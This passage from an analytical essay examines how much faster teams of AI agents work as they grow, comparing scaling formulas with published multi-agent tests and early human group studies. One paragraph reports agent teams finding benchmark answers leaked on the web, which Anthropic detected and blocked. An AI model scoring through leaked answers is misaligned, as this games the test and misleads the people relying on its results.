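where a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This number grows very slowly, from about 3.4 for 2,000 attempts to 3.9 for 10,000. (The common approximation √(2 ln N) gives 3.9 and 4.3, which is too high at both sizes.) On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 2,000 people would score about 152 and the best of 10,000 about 158.

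Because extra attempts add so little, making fewer but better ones can work better. Splitting 10,000 agents into 1,000 teams of ten lowers a(N) from about 3.9 to 3.2. If scores vary equally for teams and lone agents, the teams win when their average is more than about 0.6 standard deviations higher. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams of ten outscored single agents by 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations of the single agents' scores.

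A slow rise in the best score can still mean a big rise in the chance of solving a problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, 2,000 attempts have a 33% chance of at least one success and 10,000 have 86%. For a proof, which is either correct or not, this chance is more informative than the expected best score.

### Why 100 agents can't settle the matter

The table applies each formula to the imaginary job where it can. The last two columns compare 10,000 workers with 2,000.

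| Formula | Task it fits | 2,000 workers | 10,000 workers | Marginal speed-up | Total worker-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, λ = 1 | Separate pieces, like piles of ballots | 50 hours | 10 hours | 5 | unchanged |
| Power law, λ = 0.7 | Research with some duplication | 489 hours | 158 hours | 3.1 | 1.6 times |
| Power law, λ = 0.5 | Research with much duplication | 2,236 hours | 1,000 hours | 2.2 | 2.2 times |
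| Amdahl, 0.1% serial | Steps that must follow one another | 150 hours | 110 hours | 1.36 | 3.7 times |
| Amdahl, 1% serial | The same, with more waiting | 1,050 hours | 1,010 hours | 1.04 | 4.8 times |
| Gunther, pair cost only | Everyone changes the same data | 70 hours | 110 hours | 0.64 | 7.9 times |
| Independent search | The first success ends the job | 90 hours | 50 hours | 1.8 | 2.8 times |
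| Best of N | The highest score counts | 3.4 standard deviations above average | 3.9 above average | none | 5 times |
| Gustafson, 1% serial | The problem grows with the team | 1,980 times one worker's output | 9,900 times | 5, in work done | 5 times |

With λ = 0.5, 2,000 workers are about 15 times slower than under Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 0.1%, but adding another 8,000 workers speeds up the work by a larger factor than it would under Amdahl's law.

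Tests on small teams are a weak way to choose between the formulas, because more than one can fit the same result. If 100 agents are 90 times as fast as one, three of the formulas can match that exactly, one with λ at 0.977, another with a serial fraction of 0.11%, and the third with a per-pair overhead of about one part in 90,000.

| Speed-up over one agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
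|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 9.5 | 90 | 854 | 8,100 |
| Amdahl | 9.9 | 90 | 471 | 818 |
| Gunther, pair cost only | 10.0 | 90 | 82 | 9 |

With ten agents, the three formulas' predictions differ by about 5%, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. With 10,000, the highest prediction is about 900 times the lowest. Naam similarly compares curves that gain equally from the first doubling but later move far apart. A test with 1,000 agents would easily tell the three formulas apart. But real teams probably combine several kinds of loss, and a loss too small to notice among 1,000 agents could still dominate among 10,000.

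Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried this kind of extrapolation on a small scale. They measured how much independent evidence a team's answers contain, not how fast the team works. They fitted competing formulas to teams of up to 5 agents and used them to predict results for teams of up to 30. Their own formula was off by 12% or less on average, while a power law was off by at least 31% and an S-shaped curve by at least 68%. The choice of formula therefore mattered a great deal even when the team grew only sixfold. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the largest fixed teams in published tests had 100 agents and worked on 24-hour tasks. Predicting the speed of 10,000 agents from such tests means extrapolating a hundredfold.

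## How much faster have larger teams of agents been in tests?

Only a few tests have varied the number of agents and recorded how long the work took. In Anthropic's tests, ten agents did much better than one, while a hundred mostly reached the same results as ten, but sooner. OpenAI's tests of smaller teams suggest that doubling a team makes it 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

### Up to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5

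Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a long document about its test results and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, less than three weeks after the Navier–Stokes run. Anthropic compared single agents with teams of 10, 30 and 100. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and that the gains beyond ten were much smaller.

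After two hours, teams of 100 agents scored far higher than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time. According to the newsletter, the main advantage of more agents was getting the same result faster, which seems right for these tests.

The two-hour comparison gives every team the same time, so larger teams use more computing. If all the agents work at the same rate, 100 agents put in 200 agent-hours in two hours, while 10 put in 20. The larger team's lead could come entirely from doing ten times as much work. Ten agents would need 20 hours to do as much, and 30 would need 6 hours and 40 minutes.

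Calculating a speed-up from such results requires comparing how long each team took to reach the same score. Here, that means knowing how long ten agents took to reach the score that 100 agents had after two hours. Understanding AI reports only that the ten agents caught up with more time, so the table shows the speed-up for several possible catch-up times.

| Ten agents match the two-hour score of 100 after | Marginal speed-up from 10 to 100 agents | λ | Agent-hours used by the ten |
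|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 1.25 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 0.60 | 80 |
| 20 hours | 10 | 1 | 200 |

In the first row, adding 90 agents saves half an hour but uses eight times as many agent-hours. In the last row, it saves 18 hours, and both teams use 200 agent-hours. "The smaller team caught up later" is true of both rows, so we can't infer much from it about the parallelisation penalty.

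Ten agents may also catch up with larger teams because there is no room left to improve. Given a whole weekend, ten people can finish the same jigsaw puzzle as a hundred, but the other ninety could still help with a bigger puzzle. If the scores in Anthropic's tests levelled off near a maximum, the small gains beyond ten agents partly reflect the limits of the test.

Despite the success in these tests, Anthropic's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of its development that it could attribute to AI, according to the system card. The pace of development depends on much more than a two-hour test covers, including time spent waiting for experiments to run and for people to decide what to do next.

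### What OpenAI's results imply for λ

OpenAI sells teams of agents as the "ultra" setting of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the software company Arcade, ultra splits one hard question among four agents and merges their answers. OpenAI describes ultra as its highest-capability setting and as a way to finish complex tasks faster, so it is unclear how much of the benefit is speed.

According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the exponent in the power law, λ, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

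One can calculate λ from any two team sizes if one knows how long each took to reach the same score:

λ = log(time of smaller team / time of larger team) / log(size of larger team / size of smaller team)

In Brown's example, four agents finish twice as fast as one, so λ is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. For λ to be 0.7, the four agents would have to be about 2.6 times as fast as one.

These two values of λ give similar results in a small test but very different ones for a large team. On a job that takes one agent an hour, four agents would need 30 minutes if λ is 0.5 and about 23 minutes if it is 0.7. A few unlucky web searches could cause a seven-minute difference, so a test would need many repeats to tell the two values apart. With 10,000 agents, the same values give speed-ups of 100 and about 630. At those speed-ups, the work done in the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run would take a single agent one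 year if λ is 0.5 and more than six years if it is 0.7.

Ord's range also depends on the power law being the right formula. Amdahl's law fits Brown's example equally well if a third of the work must be done in sequence, but then no team can be more than three times as fast as one agent.

| Speed-up over one agent | 4 agents | 16 agents | 100 agents | 2,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
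| Power law, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 45 | 100 |
| Power law, λ = 0.7 | 2.6 | 7 | 25 | 204 | 631 |
| Amdahl, one third serial | 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3 | 3 |

OpenAI's published tests go up to about 16 agents, and these formulas already give noticeably different results at that size. If 16 agents are four to seven times as fast as one, as Ord's range implies, a serial fraction of one third is too high. But tests with 16 agents can't rule out a serial fraction of 1%, which would make little difference at that size and would cap any team's speed-up at 100 times.

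Ord says his range is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. The match may be a coincidence, because the economists' λ includes waste from competition between companies, whereas the agents in OpenAI's tests are on the same side and can message one another. If the agents lose about as much efficiency as competing companies do, they probably lose it for other reasons.

There is also no reason to expect λ to stay the same. Brown told Patel that OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, and Understanding AI expects that λ could rise as companies get better at this kind of training. Ord's estimate is therefore best read as a measurement of one model in one harness.

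Naam seems to reach a much gloomier conclusion from similar evidence. He finds that the clearest results for larger teams, of up to 100 agents, show logarithmic gains or worse. With logarithmic gains, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to the score. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but thinks they help much less with harder ones.

Naam and Ord can both be right, because Naam is looking at scores and Ord at time. Suppose an agent's score rises by 10 points whenever it works ten times as long, and λ is 0.6. Ten agents are then about 4 times as fast as one, 100 agents are 16 times as fast, and 10,000 are 250 times as fast. At any given moment, these teams lead a single agent by 6, 12 and 24 points. Every tenfold increase in the number of agents adds 6 points, so the score grows logarithmically while the speed follows a power law.

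By the same calculation, the Opus 5.5 scores seem to grow more slowly than logarithmically. If λ were constant and the score had room to grow, going from 10 agents to 100 should have added as many points as going from 1 to 10, but it added far fewer. Either λ falls as teams grow, or the scores were approaching a limit. A test with harder tasks could distinguish between these explanations.

### Kimi K2.5 and the longest chain of steps

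The Chinese company Moonshot AI built Agent Swarm, a system that can run up to 100 agents at once. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the company's Kimi Team, describes how it works. An orchestrator agent breaks a task into parts and starts subagents to work on them at the same time. The subagents send back only the relevant results, so the orchestrator's context doesn't fill up with everything they read.

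Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents unchanged. If it had trained them all together, it would have been hard to work out who deserved the credit for a result, since a team can reach the right answer even when one of its subagents has done its part badly. During training, the orchestrator received a reward with three terms:

Reward = a × (starting subagents) + b × (subagents finishing their subtasks) + quality of the final result

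Moonshot added the first term because orchestrators tended to fall back on using a single agent for everything, which the report calls "serial collapse". Brown's models also tended to work alone. But an orchestrator rewarded for starting subagents can start dozens that have nothing useful to do. The second term discourages this by rewarding only subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced a and b to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

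The report also measures time in a way that gives no credit for pointless subagents. It divides a task into stages and counts *critical steps*:

Critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which need 4, 6 and 20 steps, and then one more step to write the answer. The team takes 32 steps but only 22 critical steps, because the subagents work at the same time. Splitting the 20-step subtask in half between two agents would reduce the critical steps to 12, while splitting the 4-step subtask would leave them at 22, because the orchestrator would still have to wait for the 20-step subagent.

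Moonshot limited critical steps rather than total steps in both training and evaluation. Training therefore taught the orchestrator to save time but did little to encourage it to save computing. This suits a customer in a hurry, but it also means that Moonshot didn't compare the single agent and the team using equal amounts of computing.

Moonshot measured how long a single agent and a team took to reach the same score on WideSearch, a test in which agents gather many pieces of information from many sources. The score combines how many of the required items an agent finds with how many of its answers are correct. The team was 3 times as fast as the single agent at reaching a score of 30%, and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. The "up to 4.5×" in the report's abstract therefore refers to the hardest target.

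As the target rose, the team's time grew from about 0.6 to 1.6 units, a factor of 2.7, while the single agent's grew from 1.8 to just over 7, a factor of about 4. The report describes the team's time as nearly constant, though it more than doubled. From Gustafson's argument, we would expect the team to slow down less than the single agent, because a higher target means more items to find and so more work to share.

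The speed-up of 4.5 can't be tied to one team size, because the orchestrator decides how many subagents to start for each task. If it used ten agents on average for the hardest target, λ would be about 0.65, within Ord's range. If it used 100, λ would be about 0.33. The same system can also have quite different values of λ on easy and hard versions of the same task. A team of ten has a λ of 0.48 if it is 3 times as fast, and 0.65 if it is 4.5 times as fast.

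It is also unclear how much of the speed-up required separate agents. Moonshot attributes the gain to running tool calls in parallel instead of one after another. A single agent could in principle run ten web searches at once and read the results together, as long as they fit in its context. Comparing the team with a single agent that does this would show how much the other agents add.

Moonshot did make this kind of comparison for scores on BrowseComp, a test of research questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A plain single agent scored 60.6% and the team scored 78.4%. But a single agent that managed its context, for example by discarding old material when it ran out of room, scored 74.9%. Managing context therefore gave one agent about four-fifths of the team's gain over the plain agent. According to the report, the team also needed substantially fewer critical steps than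 an agent that discards its history, so it still saved time.

The team also had a large lead on Moonshot's own Swarm Bench, scoring 58.3% against 41.6% for one agent. This is weaker evidence because Moonshot designed the tasks to reward splitting the work. Some, such as downloading files in bulk and reading more than 100 documents, are obviously easy to divide.

### When the test runs out before the team does

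A test's maximum score can also make a team's contribution look smaller than it is, as on BrowseComp. Anthropic published single-agent and team results for Claude Opus 4.6, and R&D World (2026) lists later results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. The table's last column gives the reduction in wrong answers as a share of the single agent's wrong answers.

| Model | One agent | Team | Gain in points | Reduction in wrong answers |
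|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |

In points, Kimi K2.5 gained more than three times as much as Mythos 5. Yet both teams got rid of nearly half of the single agent's wrong answers. A reader who looks only at the points might conclude that teams hardly help strong models, when a strong model simply has fewer points left to gain. Among the Claude models, the benefit of a team grew from the oldest to the newest. (These comparisons are rough, because the developers used different harnesses and a team can use far more tokens than a single agent.)

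A single agent running on Mythos 5 misses 12% of the questions in BrowseComp, so even a perfect team of 10,000 could beat it by at most 12 points. The team Anthropic ran beat it by 5.3 points. BrowseComp could still be used to test whether a larger team answers the same questions sooner, but these published scores don't include times.

Another weakness of web tests is that some answers have leaked onto the web, and an agent that reads more pages is more likely to find them. When Anthropic improved its method for detecting such cases, it flagged 11 of the Opus 4.6 team's answers. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the team still got 8 of the 11 right, so its score fell by only about a quarter of a point. A thousand agents reading the web for a day could find leaked answers much more often.

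Counting discoveries avoids the problem of a maximum score, as long as there is plenty left to discover. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies security risks, told each of 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and they could coordinate on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The agents ran for a long time and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate.

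The constant rate suggests that the 45 agents were far from running out of flaws to find, since new ones should otherwise have become rarer. Ninety agents might then have found nearly twice as many per hour, but this is a guess, because one team's constant rate doesn't show what a larger team would do. The forum could have become too crowded, or more agents might have started examining the same code.

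Anthropic also compared the 45 agents with agents working independently, using two different models. The comparison can't isolate the value of the forum, because Anthropic directed the independent agents to a limited set of places in the code, while the team could look anywhere. That freedom may explain much of any difference between the two groups.

### How far the curves reach

The table shows the largest team in each test alongside the growth, twentyfold or more, that a developer would need to reach 2,000 agents. Some of these tests did not measure speed directly.

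| Test | Largest team | What the developers or researchers measured | Growth needed to reach 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | 5 | Time to finish programming tasks | 400 times |
| OpenAI's published tests | about 16 | Time and performance on benchmarks | 125 times |
| Anthropic's search for flaws | 45 | Discoveries over time, for one team size | 44 times |
| *Kimi K2.5* | up to 100, chosen by the orchestrator | Time to reach a target score | at least 20 times |
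| Wang and colleagues | 100 | Quality of results on long tasks | 20 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | Scores over time | 20 times |

For a fixed number of agents, the Opus 5.5 results come closest to what the question requires because they follow teams of several sizes over time, but the largest team had 100 agents. A team of 2,000 is 20 times as large, a bigger increase than from one agent to 16 in OpenAI's tests. If Ord's range held up to that size, 2,000 agents would be between 4.5 and 8 times as fast as 100. With a serial fraction of 1%, they would be less than twice as fast.

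## Can a team solve what one agent with the same computing cannot?

Most tests so far compare how quickly teams and single agents reach a result. To find out whether a team can also reach results that one agent can't, researchers have to give both the same total amount of computing, and few do. In the tests that did, single agents did at least as well as teams on short reasoning questions, but small teams succeeded on a few long tasks where one agent failed.

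### Two fair opponents for a team

A team can fairly be compared with one agent that has the team's whole token budget, or with the best of the same number of agents working separately. It can beat one without beating the other. Wang and colleagues found this on a task in which agents write a program that labels the points of a network. One agent scored 52.0 on average after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. A team of two, working for 6 hours each, scored 57.4, but the better of two separate agents scored 57.6, so the whole gain came from having a second attempt. Communication did help teams of ten, which scored 79.0 on average, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents.

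Many studies don't compare a team of agents with either a group of people or a single agent given the same computing. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams with four or five workers beat a single agent on a programming test. The teams also cost much more and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, so one agent might have done as well with the extra time and money.

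An uneven comparison can make a team of agents look much better than separate agents, as Anthropic's search for security flaws shows. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 10 flaws per million tokens against 3. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search. Without those, the team found about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable.

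Sometimes a team just succeeds more often at a problem that a single agent can already solve. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents had to route nine robots across a map without collisions. The team reached a good solution in all 20 runs, while a single agent and the best of three separate agents each did so in 16 of 20. The team used about 70% more answers from the model than the single agent.

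### What a handoff loses

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University make the most careful case for the single agent in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a prize-winning film was born. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates to reason before it answers.

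They tried five kinds of team. In the first, a planner broke the question into steps and passed them along a chain of agents. In the second, agents worked on separate parts at the same time. The third gave agents roles, including a sceptic and a fact-finder. The fourth had two agents debate, and the fifth had a judge choose among separate answers. The table averages the results over all models and questions.

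| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

With only 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent led, but above 1,000 its lead almost disappeared. The results are therefore stronger evidence that teams don't help with such questions than that teams do worse. The single agents also stopped reasoning earlier. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 on its own and about 500 in the chain of agents.

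Tran and Kiela's explanation is that information gets lost whenever one agent hands work to another. They rely on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A summary of a patient's file can leave out a symptom, but it can't contain more about the illness than the file does. An ideal agent with the whole file could always write the same summary and answer from that, so it can't do worse than a colleague who sees only the summary.

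Anthropic found such losses when it divided the facts of a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. Together the agents had all the facts, but the facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong choice. Single agents that had all the facts were right almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running on other Claude models were right only 17% to 36% of the time.

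In the Stanford tests, handoffs seem to explain only some of the teams' failures. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 124 questions that the chain of agents got wrong. In 23 of those, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final reply. In the rest, the chain never wrote down the correct answer. It tended to consider nearly twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, and to drift from the question.

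The theorem is also limited because it describes an ideal agent that makes full use of its context, which real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random words, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the chain of agents did clearly better. Replacing words with a mask symbol had a similar effect. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team clearly ahead.

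The theorem also assumes that one context can hold everything the team knows. If a hundred agents each read fifty different papers, perhaps no single agent could have read them all. The theorem also accounts only for the information agents have, not the work needed to use it. The axioms of mathematics already determine which proofs are valid, so an agent that knows the axioms lacks no information, but it still has to find the proof. For a problem like Navier–Stokes, the inequality is therefore very little help in predicting whether a team would do better. The budgets are also tiny compared with the Navier–Stokes run, in which an agent wrote 10,000 tokens about every four minutes.

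### Gains and losses by task

Google researchers compared teams on a wider range of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. Besides a single agent, they had four designs:

- *independent*: agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together
- *centralised*: a coordinating agent hands out work and checks what comes back
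- *decentralised*: agents discuss the task with one another and seek agreement
- *hybrid*: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk among themselves

The table shows relative changes from the single agent's score on five of the six tests.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Best design with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% (decentralised) |
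| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% (decentralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% (hybrid) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% (hybrid) |

On the sixth test, which involves typing commands to a computer, independent agents gained about 2% and centralised teams lost 19%. Across all results, teams lowered the score by an average of 0.3%.

Assessing a merger is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can examine its operations. At the other extreme, a player makes a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks on a grid, which leaves little to divide. One team assigned an agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left one agent doing the only necessary work.

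Teams also tended not to improve on a single agent that could already solve more than about 45% of a test. The office tasks are an exception, and the researchers' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best.

In the independent design, the program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or picking the best, so a good answer could get lost among bad ones. The design's poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how well separate agents would do if a proper checker picked the best answer.

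The budgets also may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report that all designs used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 13.6 for hybrid teams, although the two had almost the same success rate. If they had used the same number of tokens, their successes per token would have been almost the same too. If the teams used more tokens, their losses look worse and their gain in financial analysis looks less impressive.

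The study's most quoted number is 17.2, the factor by which independent agents amplify errors. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, describe it as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. It cannot mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed more than half the time.

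The number comes from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' transcripts. It estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. On this measure, centralised teams score 4.4, hybrid teams 5.1 and decentralised teams 7.8. Actual failure rates differ far less, with independent teams failing 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The number is also hard to interpret because the same paper reports no coordination failures among independent agents, which don't coordinate. The measure didn't significantly predict success either, so it is weak evidence that agents need supervision.

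### A game that only teams finished

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley reached a very different conclusion with longer tasks. They gave identical agents a shared folder and no roles. Each agent had to start with a different approach and post its findings in a common log. It was to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep some variation of its own.

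One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules, controls and goal by trying things. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails most of the 25 games, and counted how often agents completed all of a game's levels.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the separate agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
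| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

On a game called LP85, single agents failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts. When the researchers gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had, its success rate on the game's levels peaked at 10%. On another game, SB26, the team finished 15% of the time and the best of five separate agents finished about 8% of the time. The single agent with five times the moves never finished.

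This is the best evidence so far that a team can do something one agent can't. In the Opus 5.5 tests, by contrast, smaller teams caught up when they had more time. But 64 failures don't prove that a single agent can't succeed, since an agent with a 4% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 attempts about one time in 14. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of five such agents would succeed is less than 20%, far below the team's 65%.

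The teams were allowed as many moves as the same number of separate agents, but they wrote nearly twice as many tokens. The extra tokens can't explain the whole difference in results, because adding separate agents until they matched the teams would have taken about four to five times the teams' tokens.

When the researchers instead divided one agent's usual moves among five, the team did worse than the single agent on both games. So whether a team can outperform one agent can depend on the move budget, even for the same game and model, because each agent needs enough moves to learn something worth sharing.

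The gains were also concentrated in some of the games. Teams of five completed only 4 of the 25, and on 7 they got slightly less far than separate agents. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve the benchmark easily, so for anyone who has access to a better model, switching to it improves results more than adding four agents.

Another task was to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. Sixty single agents and twenty teams of three each had three hours, so both groups had 180 agent-hours in total. The best team filled 94.5% of the space and the best single agent 88.3%. A single Sonnet agent given 72 hours, eight times the winning team's 9 agent-hours, reached only 89.1%. However, that was the best of 12 such runs, while the winning team was the best of 20.

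The agents on the winning team built on each other's work. One agent proposed placing each shape where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent read the idea in the log, wrote a faster version and tried every orientation of each shape. A third noticed that touching the walls should count too.

A team of four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also succeeded in shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, reaching 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best of four separate agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human version was 2,461 bytes.

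Park and colleagues explain these relays with a simple model. Suppose one agent needs 1 hour for the first half of a task and 9 for the second, while another needs 8 and 2. Separately, each takes 10 hours. If they share the result of the first half as soon as either has it, they need only 3. In general, for a task with several stages,

Time of the best separate agent = the smallest of the agents' total times

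Time of the team = the sum of the smallest times at each stage

The difference can be large. Suppose a task has ten stages, each of which takes an agent 10 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A single agent needs 100 hours on average, the fastest of five separate agents needs about 66, and a team of five needs 20. With a limit of 50 hours, a single agent would finish 3% of the time, at least one of five separate agents would finish 15% of the time, and the team would almost always finish. A researcher who set that limit might well conclude that only a team can solve the task.

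But in this model, one agent with 250 hours would do exactly as well as five agents with 50 each. The model explains why communicating agents beat separate ones, but not why a lone agent with five times the moves did so badly at LP85. Perhaps the lone agent settled on a wrong idea of the rules and used its extra moves pursuing it, whereas five agents started from five ideas. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the agents that barely improved in their second six hours may have had the same problem.

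### Two thousand agents and one mouse brain

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger comparison, run with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the research institute Scripps Research. PerturbAI had switched off or disturbed different genes in mice and recorded what happened in about 8 million brain cells. Nearly 2,000 agents then looked for explanations. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, they finished in 32 minutes, while the company estimates people would have needed months to a year. That estimate assumes people would work through the genes one at a time, and nobody tested a human team.

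Each agent studied one gene disturbance and searched the scientific literature, and the researchers combined their reports into an atlas. One agent noticed that disturbing DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease resembling Parkinson's, made cells more active in producing cholesterol. According to *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* in Tom's Guide, this and the other findings are leads that scientists still have to test.

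OpenAI compared the many agents with a single agent. In the largest test, the single agent cited 11 references and the many agents cited more than 700. Biologists also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that the biologists preferred the many agents' report in 75% of judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, with the rest ties.

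The comparison shows that one agent covers only a little of a very large body of material in a single pass. That is useful to know, but almost any way of dividing the material might have fixed the problem. Two thousand agents working for 32 minutes put in about 1,070 agent-hours, which would take a single agent more than six weeks. A fair comparison would give one agent those six weeks to work through the genes one by one, starting each with an empty context, and it would probably write much the same reports.

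The reports on the project also don't describe the agents exchanging messages while they worked. If the agents didn't, they weren't a team in the sense used here, and the atlas can't show any coordination gain. The biologists judged qualities such as novelty and how well the evidence supported each explanation, so their preference doesn't measure accuracy. A report with more references may also simply look more convincing.

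### Does checking progress make the difference?

Understanding AI notes that the Microsoft and Berkeley teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The studies may therefore be compatible, with teams helping when the work is too much for one context and the agents can tell which partial results to build on. The puzzle games met both of these conditions, while Stanford's questions met neither.

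Park and colleagues offer some support from a test where checking was harder. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and its official checker runs only after the agents finish. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 52.5% for single agents and 62.4% for the better of two separate agents. With so few trials, the 1.7-point gap between the teams and the better of two separate agents could be chance, but the teams showed no sign of the large gains seen in the games.

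The 12 tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues provide another test. Two of them graded only the final file, and on those the average team of ten narrowly beat the best of ten separate agents once and lost once. On the other ten tasks, teams won seven times and lost three. This fits the explanation, but two tasks are far too few to confirm it. In one of the three losses, the agents could check their work as often as they liked, but almost every attempt scored zero, so they had hardly any progress to share.

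Financial analysis fits less well. Google's agents reasoned for only about 4,800 tokens, yet teams did far better than single agents. The filings they read may have been much longer, though. But independent agents achieved 57 of the 81 percentage points of improvement without communicating. It seems that easily divided work can favour several agents even when it is short, just as several people can count ballots faster than one.

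How agents communicate could also explain part of the disagreement. Most of the Stanford teams had a planner or an agent that merged the answers, whereas the Microsoft and Berkeley teams shared a common log. When Wang and colleagues replaced their forum with a manager who assigned all the work, teams of ten did worse than separate agents on all three tasks they compared. Nobody in these studies varied task length, the checker and the means of communication one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

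Open problems in mathematics only partly meet the checking condition. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is correct, but not that it brings the proof closer, and in the *Danus* run only about a fifth of the verified facts supported the final theorem. One task in the study by Wang and colleagues was easier in this respect because people had already laid out the steps. Agents filled in missing proofs in an existing Lean project, and their score was the share they filled. With a fairly small model, teams of ten averaged 23.2 out of 100, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents led by about a point.

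## How well do large groups of people scale?

Nobody knows how much faster 10,000 people would solve a hard problem than 2,000 would. Controlled experiments on people have mostly used small teams, and most of the evidence on larger groups comes from projects whose size researchers didn't control. Output usually grows more slowly than the number of people, but estimates of λ for human groups run from about 0.1 to 1.3, which is too wide a range to be a good benchmark for agents.

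### Why eight people pulled no harder than seven

In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope, alone and in groups. In his best-known figures, published in 1913, each member of a pair pulls 93% as hard as someone alone. The share falls to 77% in a group of four, 56% in a group of seven and 49% in a group of eight. Groups of seven and eight therefore both pull about as hard as 3.9 people pulling separately, so adding the eighth person doesn't increase the total.

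The share falls by about seven percentage points with each added person. At that rate, 15 people would exert no force, which is absurd, so we can't extrapolate from these figures to groups of thousands.

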